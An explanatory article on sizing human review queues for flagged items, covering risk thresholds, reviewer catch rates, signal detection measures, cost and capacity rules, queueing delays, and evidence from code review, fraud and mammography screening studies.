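# Review Volume and Missed Errors in Human Review Queues

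## What a review queue does and where errors escape

A review queue is the set of items that an automated system holds back for a person to approve or reject. Banks keep such queues for suspicious payments, translation agencies for doubtful machine translations, and software companies for risky code changes. Everything else goes through unreviewed. This arrangement makes sense because most items are sound and people are slower and more expensive than the software that produces the items.

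Whoever runs a review queue must decide how many items to send to it. Sending more items leaves fewer errors among the unreviewed ones. But it can also make reviewers less likely to catch an error in each item they read, for reasons such as hurry or boredom. If their detection rate falls far enough, they catch fewer errors in total with a larger queue than with a smaller one.

### One item, from score to decision

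A model first gives each item a risk score, an estimate of how likely the item is to be wrong or to do harm. The system automatically approves items that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Some systems score confidence instead and send items below the threshold to a person. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, the system accepts the software's output if confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise sends the document to a person.

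*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a large system of this kind that Meta runs for changes to its own code. RADAR first applies fixed rules, which send some changes, such as those to open-source code, to a person whatever their risk. A model then ranks the remaining changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. A change written by an AI coding tool continues only if it ranks among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an automated source with a good record. For code that people have written, the default cut-off is the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the code and looks for signs of danger. Changes that fail any step join the human review queue. The rest go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

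### Two ways for an error to escape

Some errors score too low to be sent to a person, so the system approves them along with the sound items. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk model of this sort aims to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that would cause an incident. Even a model that met this target would leave 40% of the harmful changes among the 90% it did not flag.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) reports how often errors escaped this way in three fraud datasets. On average, the policy sent 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases to people. Among the cases it approved automatically, 1.384%, 0.0134% and 1.931% were errors, all within the required limits of 2%, 0.1% and 2%. In the first dataset, about 14 in every thousand automatically approved cases were therefore errors that no reviewer saw. When the limit was set to 0.1% for all three datasets,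 automatic approval fell to zero in the first and to 3.4% of cases in the third.

Other errors reach a reviewer, who looks at the item and approves it. It is easy to leave these errors out of the estimates when planning a queue. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) shows translation agencies how to estimate the errors that remain after review, on the stated assumption that reviewers find and correct every error they are given. In its example, six of ten translated segments have errors. If an agency sends the six worst-scoring segments to reviewers, three of the errors are among them, so the agency would estimate that three errors remain. If the reviewers miss one of the errors they were sent, four remain.

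Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counts errors by both routes in a system where AI agents' riskier commands wait for human approval. Dangerous actions that the software lets through are "guard-misses", and those that an overloaded reviewer approves are "fatigue-misses". The second label is a bit narrow for general use. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the load passes a set capacity, but Turan concedes that real reviewers err even when fresh. Some errors are also hard to see. The experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may struggle to notice when a diagnostic AI has malfunctioned, and a long queue isn't needed to explain this.

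### Counting what reviewers do

The table below sorts the decisions in a small invented queue of 250 items, 50 of which contain an error.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Sound items | 32 | 168 | 200 |
| Total | 74 | 176 | 250 |

Prevalence is the share of items in the queue that contain an error, here 50 out of 250, or 20%. The catch rate, q, is the share of those errors that reviewers stop, here 42 out of 50, or 84%. A false alarm is a sound item that a reviewer rejects. Reviewers reject 32 of the 200 sound items, so the false-alarm rate is 16%. The yield is the number of errors stopped, here 42. It equals R(n) × q, where n is the number of items sent to reviewers and R(n), the routed errors, is the number of errors among them.

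In daily operation, only the figures in the bottom row are available: 74 rejections and 176 approvals. The 8 missed errors look the same as the 168 good approvals, so finding them takes extra work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that operators report how often reviewers accept machine errors and how often they change outputs that were already right, but it does not measure either rate.

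Both rates matter because a catch rate alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer who rejects every item catches 100% of errors but is useless, because they also reject every correct item.

### Seeing an error and being willing to reject it

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Its modern form dates from the early 1950s, and *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) sets out the basic version. Applied to a review queue, the theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Items with errors give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, and a sound item can look worse than a faulty one. The reviewer rejects an item when the impression passes a certain level.

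The theory describes the impressions from each kind of item with a bell curve (a normal distribution) and, in the simplest version, gives both curves the same width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the level at which the reviewer starts rejecting. A higher c means that the reviewer wants more evidence and rejects fewer items. The two rates follow:

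- catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d' = 2 and c = 0, the catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%, as in the table above. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject but can tell bad items from good ones as well as before, c might rise to 0.6 while d' stays at 2. The catch rate then drops to Φ(0.4), or 66%, and the false-alarm rate to Φ(−1.6), or 5%.

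A loss of sensitivity can produce the same catch rate. In the last row below, the criterion stays at 0 and d' drops to 0.8. The counts are for the same invented queue of 250 items.

| d' | c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors stopped, of 50 | Sound items rejected, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 42 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 66% | 5% | 33 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 66% | 34% | 33 | 69 |

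A fall in the catch rate from 84% to 66% does not by itself show whether reviewers became less willing to flag errors (a higher criterion) or less able to see them (lower sensitivity). In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) raise this problem with decades of research on attention, much of which recorded little besides detections. False alarms help separate the two cases because they fall when the criterion rises and increase when sensitivity drops. But Skinner and Giesbrecht also point out that if false alarms were already close to zero, they have no room to fall, so the two cases look alike. The difference matters because instructions and incentives can change a reviewer's criterion, while a reviewer who cannot see the error needs help such as more time or better information.

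The share of correct decisions is a worse guide still. In the invented queue, the reviewer with c = 0 gets 210 of 250 items right, or 84%. With c = 0.6 the figure is 222, or 89%. A manager who tracked accuracy would see an improvement on the day that nine more errors got through. To avoid this trap, Wixted works backwards from the two observed rates, with z as the inverse of Φ (NORM.S.INV in Excel):

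- d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who watch AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness, so it is reasonable to use it for review queues. The equal-width assumption is less secure. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 professional airport screeners examined 128 images of bags, half of them containing a prohibited item, under normal instructions and under instructions that made them more willing to reject bags. Their d' fell when they were more willing to reject, although it should have stayed the same if it measured only how well people see.

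A possible explanation is that prohibited items vary a lot in difficulty, which spreads out the impressions they leave and makes their curve wider than the one for harmless bags. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second measure next to d':

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for sound items divided by the width of the curve for items with errors. When s = 1, the formula gives d' again. The suggested value for baggage is s = 0.5. Errors in most queues probably vary in difficulty too, so when the rejection rate has shifted, a modest change in d' is weak evidence that reviewers have become better or worse at seeing errors.

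### What "the queue is growing" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and each can lower the catch rate by its own route.

If reviewers each get more items, they have less time for each item or have to work longer, and either can cause them to miss more errors.

Higher volume may mean a longer backlog, with more items waiting at a given moment. A backlog can grow even while each reviewer handles the same number of items a day as before, if slightly more arrive than leave. Adams and colleagues report thousands of pending reviews in some large groups at Meta and a falling share of changes reviewed within 24 hours. When there is a backlog, time spent on one item delays the others, though this does not by itself make reviewers careless. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs time spent checking one draft against the other work that is waiting. As congestion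 grows, the reviewer puts less effort into each draft and stops checking the ones that seem safe enough. This result is for an idealised reviewer and is not based on observations of real ones.

The share of queued items that contain errors, or prevalence, may also fall. This happens when the review threshold is lowered and the risk score predicts errors reasonably well, because the added items have lower scores and are less likely to contain errors than those already in the queue. Reviewers who seldom see an error may come to expect that the next item is fine.

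Lowering the threshold tends to increase the workload per reviewer and the backlog while reducing the share of queued items that contain errors. These changes are easy to confuse because they tend to happen together. An operator who doubles both the volume and the staff can keep the workload per person and the backlog where they were, but a smaller share of the items in the queue will still contain errors.

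Clinic records offer some support for keeping the meanings separate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders about recommended care. The number of patient visits a clinician handled in a year had no detectable link with how often the clinician accepted reminders, but the likelihood of acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also dropped by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, which the study used as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A count of total work would not have shown either link. However, the study compared clinicians rather than running an experiment, and accepting a reminder is not the same as catching an error, since ignoring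 one is often right.

### An invented stream of 10,000 items a day

To give these quantities a size, suppose that 10,000 items arrive each day and that 100 of them contain an error. Both numbers are invented. With no review at all, 100 errors escape daily. With a queue of n items, the number that escape is

(100 − R(n)) + R(n) × (1 − q) = 100 − R(n) × q

The first term counts errors that never reach a reviewer, and the second counts errors that a reviewer sees but misses. If reviewers checked all 10,000 items, the first term would be zero and every error that escaped would be one a reviewer missed.

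Lowering the threshold never increases the first term, but its effect on the total depends on q. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of routed errors by a tenth. The yield then grows only if the catch rate stays above 1/1.1, or about 91%, of its old value. If reviewers used to catch 84% of errors, the larger queue stops fewer errors than the smaller one did once their catch rate falls below about 76%.

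## Setting the threshold when every review is equally reliable

If reviewers catch the same share of errors however many items they get, the right threshold depends on how likely each item is to contain an error, how much harm an uncaught error does and how much effort a review takes. Later sections drop this assumption about reviewers.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item contains an error, L the loss if that error gets through, and k the cost of one review. If the system approves the item automatically, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews it, the operator pays k, and the error still gets through with probability p(1 − q), so the expected cost is k + p(1 − q)L. Review is the cheaper choice when

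p × q × L > k

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. In a made-up example with a loss of 500, a catch rate of 0.9 and a review cost of 3, an item is worth reviewing if p is above 3 / (0.9 × 500), or 0.67%. Even an item that is 99% likely to be sound is therefore worth reviewing. If reviewers caught only half the errors, the cut-off would rise to 1.2%, because each review would prevent less loss on average.

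Reviewers also reject some sound items, and that has a cost too, such as a delayed payment or an angry customer. Let f be the false-alarm rate and a the cost of one false alarm. Review now pays when pqL > k + (1 − p)fa, which rearranges to

p > (k + fa) / (qL + fa)

Suppose reviewers reject 5% of sound items and each false alarm costs 40 (both numbers are invented). Then fa is 2, and the cut-off rises from 0.67% to 5/452, or 1.1%. An operator who leaves false alarms out of the calculation will send too many items to review.

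When losses differ between items, a single cut-off for p does not work. A payment of 10,000 with a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of 50, while a payment of 100 with a 10% chance has an expected loss of 10. The larger payment should go to a reviewer first, although it is much less likely to be fraudulent. The cost rule handles this if the operator applies it using each item's own L.

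### The capacity rule

An operator may instead base the threshold on the size of the team. If reviewers can handle n items a day, the system sends them the n riskiest, and the threshold is the lowest score among those items. This rule requires no estimate of L or k, and the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities as long as they rank the items correctly.

The two rules agree only if the number of items worth reviewing equals the number the team can review. If the team is too small, the system approves some items that are worth reviewing, and the operator can work out what another reviewer would be worth. If the team is too large, the capacity rule sends reviewers some items that cost more to review than the reviews save. However, when reviewers are on salary and have nothing else to do, the cost k of an extra review is almost zero, so the operator may as well use the time.

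The rules also give different results when risky payments surge. Suppose fraudsters target a bank and the number of risky payments doubles. The queue roughly doubles too under the cost rule, but it stays at n under the capacity rule, so the system approves payments that it would have held the day before.

### Five sizes of queue

Suppose the operator can choose among five review volumes for the invented stream of 10,000 items a day, 100 of which contain an error. The last column adds the cost of the reviews to the loss from escaped errors, with k = 3 and L = 500, and leaves out false alarms.

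| Review volume | Routed errors | Errors per 100 added items | Escaped errors, perfect reviewer | Escaped errors, 90% catch rate | Daily cost, 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 55 | 28,100 |
| 500 | 70 | 6.7 | 30 | 37 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 3 | 15 | 23.5 | 14,750 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 0.9 | 6 | 15.4 | 13,700 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.075 | 0 | 10 | 35,000 |

When q is fixed, escaped errors fall with every increase in review volume, whether reviewers catch all the errors they see or 90% of them. This is because each larger queue contains more errors and reviewers catch the same share of them. Under this assumption, the only reason not to review everything is the expense.

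Reviewing 2,000 items is the cheapest of the five options. The last thousand of these have an error rate of 0.9%, which is above the cut-off of 0.67%. The remaining 8,000 items have an error rate of 0.075%, and reviewing them would cost 24,000 to prevent a loss of 2,700. Including the cost of false alarms raises the cut-off to 1.1%, so the operator should then stop at 1,000 items.

The figure to compare with the cut-off is the error rate among the items that a lower threshold would add. The average error rate across all reviewed items can be misleading. If reviewers check all 10,000 items, the average is 1%, which is above the 0.67% cut-off. Full review does cost less than no review, which would cost 50,000 a day, but it costs more than twice as much as a queue of 2,000.

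The same table shows the value of adding review capacity. If the team can review only 500 items, the next 500 go unreviewed, and they contain 15 errors. Reviewing them would cost 1,500 and prevent a loss of 6,750, so the operator should hire more reviewers.

### The reject option and the risk-coverage curve

Engineers have long built classifiers that can decline to decide. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In Chow's version, a wrong answer carries a fixed penalty and declining to answer carries a smaller one. The classifier declines whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. Researchers call this the "reject option", which is confusing in a review queue because the classifier "rejects"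 an item by passing it to a person.

With the invented costs above, Chow's cut-off would be 3/500, or 0.6%. The cost rule gives 0.67% because reviewers miss some of the errors sent to them. The two cut-offs are equal only if q is 1.

A risk-coverage curve shows the coverage and risk at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of items that the system approves automatically, and risk is the error rate among those items. In the invented stream, a queue of 500 gives 95% coverage and a risk of 0.32%, a queue of 1,000 gives 90% and 0.17%, and a queue of 2,000 gives 80% and 0.075%. The queue of 1,000 is the smallest of the three that would satisfy an operator who must keep the risk below 0.2%.

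The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area means a better score. Turan measured an area of 0.374 for a language model that scored the risk of 125 commands from AI agents, chosen to be hard to judge. About two-thirds of the commands were dangerous by Turan's labels, so an uninformative score would have had an area of about 0.66.

Turan then assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake: 1 for sending a safe command to a person, 5 for approving a command that needed permission, and 50 for approving one that the system should have blocked. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. A stronger model reduced the area only to 0.351 and could safely approve only a small fraction of the commands. This result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio, as Turan acknowledges, and on the choice of hard cases. But choosing the threshold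 that minimizes the total penalty will tend towards full review wherever escaped errors carry a high penalty and the score is poor at picking out safe items, a weakness that lowering the threshold doesn't fix.

With a queue of 2,000, the curve includes the 6 errors that the system approves but also leaves out the 9.4 that reviewers miss. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 95% would stop 4.7 more errors a day, compared with 5.4 from keeping the rate at 90% and sending them the other 8,000 items too.

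### Choosing the reviewer as well as the item

Chow's rule does not depend on who reviews the item. Learning to defer, a method that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also estimates how likely the reviewer is to get it right. Later versions make this estimate for each member of a team, then assign the item to the reviewer or classifier most likely to be right.

Without a limit on workload, this would send every case to an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything. Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a method called DeCCaF to deal with this problem. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud in each case, and a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about it. The second model is trained on past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what an ordinary work log contains.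 A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's worth, to get as many right as it can without exceeding anyone's capacity. Because the cases are assigned together, the best analyst's limited time can go to those where it makes the most difference. In the version that allows for costs, expensive mistakes count for more.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on one million synthetic bank account applications. These were generated from real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications for review. The researchers set its threshold at two levels, so that it flagged either 5% or 15% of the legitimate applications in the validation data. They then divided the flagged cases equally or nearly equally among nine simulated analysts and the classifier.

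The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 flagged cases, where a missed fraud costs 1 and wrongly rejecting a legitimate application costs 0.057.

| Who decides the flagged cases | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system rejects them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
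| Analysts and classifier, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

With the same people doing the same number of reviews, DeCCaF reduced the weighted error total by about 15% at the lower alert rate and 9% at the higher one, compared with random assignment. The researchers also tested both alert rates with false rejections given one-fifth and five times their original weight, which made six scenarios. DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method in five. In the sixth, which combined the lower alert rate with the lowest weight on false rejections, it did no better than random assignment.

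These numbers can't be used to decide which alert rate is better, because they leave out the fraud that was never flagged and because the researchers generated a new team of analysts for each scenario. Prevalence did fall as the queue grew, from about 11% of flagged cases at the 5% setting to about 6% at the 15% setting. The biggest limitation is that the simulated analysts never tire. Capacity limits how many cases they get, but their error rates stay the same throughout a full day.

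Alves and colleagues point out that a system like this may assign the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record will then look worse than it should. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases for comparison.

### Thresholds in breast screening

Breast screening offers a test on real cases, with years of follow-up. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to this procedure or to one in which software determined how many radiologists would read the images. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, so the threshold controlled only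 the second reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are the closest screening comes to a count of missed errors, although some may not have been visible on the original images.

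| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a decrease. Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, where this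 worry is greatest.

The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold, because radiologists could see the risk score as they read, and the software marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores. The researchers intended this to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and slower to recall women in low-risk ones. The trial supports the claim that, with this help, a programme can drop the second reading for more than nine in ten examinations without a large rise in missed cancers.

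A trial in Spain tested something closer to a review queue with automatic approval. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software labelled 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read each of the other 11,384. This took 22,768 readings, compared with 62,602 if two radiologists had read every examination. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, but recalls rose by about 15%, more than the trial's margin allowed. A programme that copied this design would have to count those extra recalls as a drawback.

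### When the scores are wrong

The cost rule requires calibrated values of p, meaning that about 2% of the items scored at 2% contain errors, and likewise for other scores. If errors are twice as common as the scores imply, an operator who sets the cut-off at 0.67% will skip review of items whose true risk is as high as 1.3%. The capacity rule would still pick the same items, because doubling every probability does not change their order.

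To find miscalibration, an operator can group items by score and compare the predicted number of errors in each group with the actual number. Below the threshold, the operator must have a sample of the automatically approved items checked. Above it, the number of items reviewers reject is a convenient but biased estimate of the actual number, because it leaves out errors that reviewers miss and includes sound items that they wrongly reject. A model retrained on those decisions will learn to treat the missed errors as sound items.

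Small gaps between predicted and actual rates matter when the cut-off is low. Alves and colleagues report average gaps of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points for their classifiers. They measured these gaps on flagged cases and gave serious mistakes extra weight, so the figures do not apply directly to other queues. Still, a one-point gap is larger than the cut-off in the invented example.

Some errors get a very low score because the model is confidently wrong about them. Six of the errors in the invented stream are among the 8,000 lowest-scoring items, and finding them would take more than 1,300 reviews per error. If they are scattered at random, reviewing half of the 8,000 leaves the error rate in the other half unchanged at 0.075%. On a risk-coverage curve, risk stays flat over this stretch as coverage falls. Reviewers might catch these errors if the scores were better, but they won't catch them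 through a modest change in the threshold.

Confident errors can also be concentrated in one type of item, and a good overall result can hide them. The MASAI trial may be an example. Radiologists with AI support found more invasive cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 against 40 without it. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software gives lobular cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support this, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap. An operator who sees a similar pattern can check how the model scored the escaped errors of that type. If most scored far below the threshold, the model probably cannot recognise such errors.

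Drift is a change in the items, the errors or the equipment after the operator has set the threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software alongside normal screening at two London services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

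The software still ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones about as well as before. Only the scale of its scores had changed, so the old threshold flagged a different share of women. New equipment may be one reason. In the older images from five services, the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same maker.

Under the cost rule, this kind of drift changes the size of the queue, so an operator can see it before learning which items had errors. Reviewers will complain about a sudden jump, but a drop is easier to miss because it looks like a quiet week. In the MASAI trial, the makers had calibrated the software to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% got one, so fewer women than planned had a second reading. Under the capacity rule, the queue never changes size, so the operator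 has to watch the score of the last item that gets in.

Neither check is precise over short periods. Kelly and colleagues found that the mix of women who came for screening varied widely from week to week, which made drift hard to detect. Counting missed cancers would have taken even longer, because only 73 cancers were detected among 9,266 women.

The worst case is a new kind of error that gets the same scores as sound items, such as a fraud technique missing from the model's training data. The queue stays the same size, the last item in it has the usual score, and reviewers find as many errors as before. The operator learns about the new errors only from complaints and losses, or from checking items that the system approved.

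## How less time per item lowers the catch rate

It is unrealistic to expect the catch rate to stay the same when the queue grows but the team does not. If reviewers have 1,800 minutes a day between them and the queue doubles, either each item gets half the time or some items wait for another day. The harm depends on how close the team already is to its limit.

### Why waits grow near full capacity

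Utilisation, written ρ, is the work that arrives in a period divided by the work reviewers can do in that period. If 16 items arrive each hour and each takes 3 minutes, a single reviewer has 48 minutes of work an hour and a utilisation of 80%.

A reviewer with 12 spare minutes an hour will still often have a backlog, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The reviewer cannot use a quiet period to work on items that have not arrived yet, so the backlog from a busy period can only be cleared in later spare time. The less spare time there is, the longer the backlog takes to clear.

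The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a review starts. It applies to one reviewer and to items that arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

Here v measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The table uses an invented reviewer who takes 3 minutes per item on average, with v = 1.

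| Utilisation | Average wait | Average number of items waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 3.2 |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 8.1 |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 18 |
| 99% | 297 minutes | 98 |

The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. At 90% utilisation, 0.3 items arrive per minute and each waits 27 minutes on average, so an average of 8.1 are waiting. An operator who knows the size of the backlog and the daily arrivals can also use the law to estimate the wait without timing any items.

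Raising utilisation from 90% to 99% takes only 10% more items but makes the average wait 11 times as long. An operator who lowered the threshold slightly last year without trouble may therefore get a large backlog from the same change this year. Waits are shorter when several reviewers share a queue than when one reviewer works at the same utilisation, but they still rise steeply near 100%.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. The waits in the table would halve if every review took exactly 3 minutes (v = 0), and would be two and a half times as long if a few very long reviews raised v to 4. Items that arrive in bursts, such as payments on the last day of the month, also lengthen the waits. Kingman's approximation accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + v) with the same measure of variation for the gaps between arrivals. If that measure is 3 instead of 1, the waits in the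 table roughly double.

### Longer waits or shorter reviews

When items arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the average wait keeps growing. Suppose the reviewers in the invented stream spend 3.6 minutes on each item. Their 1,800 minutes a day cover 500 items. If the operator lowers the threshold and 600 items a day arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 20 working days it contains 2,000 items, and a new item waits four working days.

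Reviewers can avoid a growing backlog by spending a little under 3 minutes on each item. They may do so without being told to, since everyone can see the backlog grow but missed errors usually go unnoticed. The operator can also let some items through unreviewed, which amounts to raising the threshold again.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that volume times time per item cannot exceed the reviewer time available. The paper discusses institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work and AI makes that work easier to produce. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, not a forecast, but the calculation shows why hiring may only postpone the choice between longer waits and shorter reviews.

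### A curve for the catch rate

How much a shorter review matters depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo assume that the easiest errors come to light first and that each further minute finds fewer. They write the probability that an item still contains an undetected error after a review of length t as

p(t) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κt)

Here p₀ is the probability of an error before review, and p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes. The rate κ measures how fast the reviewer finds the rest. Dividing by p₀ gives the share of errors missed, and subtracting that from 1 gives the catch rate:

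q = (1 − p∞/p₀) × (1 − e^(−κt))

For the invented stream, suppose reviewers can never find 5% of the errors and κ is 1 per minute. Then q = 0.95(1 − e^(−t)), with t in minutes. Reviewers find 60% of the errors in the first minute, another 22% in the second and 8% in the third.

The table divides the 1,800 minutes equally among the items. Because the curve is an assumption, the last two columns show the results if reviewers find errors at half or twice the assumed speed.

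| Review volume | Minutes per item | Catch rate | Catch rate at half speed | Catch rate at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 500 | 3.6 | 92% | 79% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 79% | 56% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 56% | 34% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 16% | 8% | 29% |

Going from 200 items to 500 cuts the time per item by 60% but lowers the catch rate by only 3 percentage points, because reviewers were spending most of that time on items they had effectively finished checking. Going from 500 to 1,000 lowers the catch rate by 13 points, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by another 23. An operator who has raised the volume once without harm therefore can't assume the next increase will be harmless too. Whether reviewers still catch more errors in total also depends on how many more errors the larger queue contains, which a later section covers.

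The curve probably overstates the catch rate for very short reviews. A reviewer has to open an item and understand what it is before noticing anything wrong with it. If that takes half a minute, a reviewer with 2,000 items and 0.9 minutes for each has 0.4 minutes left to look for errors, and the catch rate falls from 56% to 31%. With 10,000 items, the reviewer would have 11 seconds for each and would run out of time before starting to look for errors.

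### Which items a busy reviewer skips

Dividing time equally is wasteful if reviewers can tell which items look risky. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer would do who wanted to minimise the total cost of escaped errors and delay. Let θ be the cost of one reviewer-minute, including the delay it causes to everything else in the queue. With p and L as in the cost rule, a review at first reduces the expected loss by κpL per minute. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

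p > θ / (κL)

Above that level, the best review time is ln(κpL/θ)/κ. For simplicity, this part of the model leaves out errors that nobody can find. The table uses the invented loss of 500 and κ = 1 per minute.

| Cost of a reviewer-minute | Lowest risk worth checking | Time spent on an item with 10% risk | Share of errors missed in such items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.9 minutes | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.3 minutes | 10% |
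| 25 | 5% | 0.7 minutes | 50% |

A busier queue raises θ, so reviewers in effect apply a second threshold of their own. If an operator sets the official threshold at 1% but busy reviewers look properly only at items above 5%, the items between 1% and 5% count as reviewed without being properly checked. Lowering the official threshold further would add more of these items.

The value of θ also depends on how much checking the other items need. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, the number of drafts stays the same but risky drafts become more common. This makes reviewers' time scarcer and raises the lowest risk worth checking from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% risk of error would no longer get a review. The same could happen at a bank during a wave of fraud, when many more payments need a careful look.

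The model is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose its numbers for illustration. It assumes that reviewers know the risk of each item and the harm from delay, which real reviewers have to guess. It also treats errors as accidents, but a fraudster who learned which cases get little attention could target those. The model does show that catch rates can fall in a busy queue even if reviewers are not lazy or bored. If that is happening, telling them to be more careful will not help much unless they also get more time.

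### Errors that come back as work

A missed error often returns to the same team as a complaint or a correction. *Queue & AI* counts this rework as part of the load, so shorter reviews can leave a team with more to do.

Suppose a team reviews 100 items, 10 of which contain an error, and each escaped error later takes the team an hour to fix. With the assumed curve above, cutting review time from 3.6 to 1.8 minutes per item saves 180 minutes of review and adds about 79 minutes of rework, a net saving of about 101 minutes. Cutting it again to 0.9 minutes saves another 90 minutes of review but adds about 137 minutes of rework. The second cut therefore adds about 47 minutes of work overall, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry even more.

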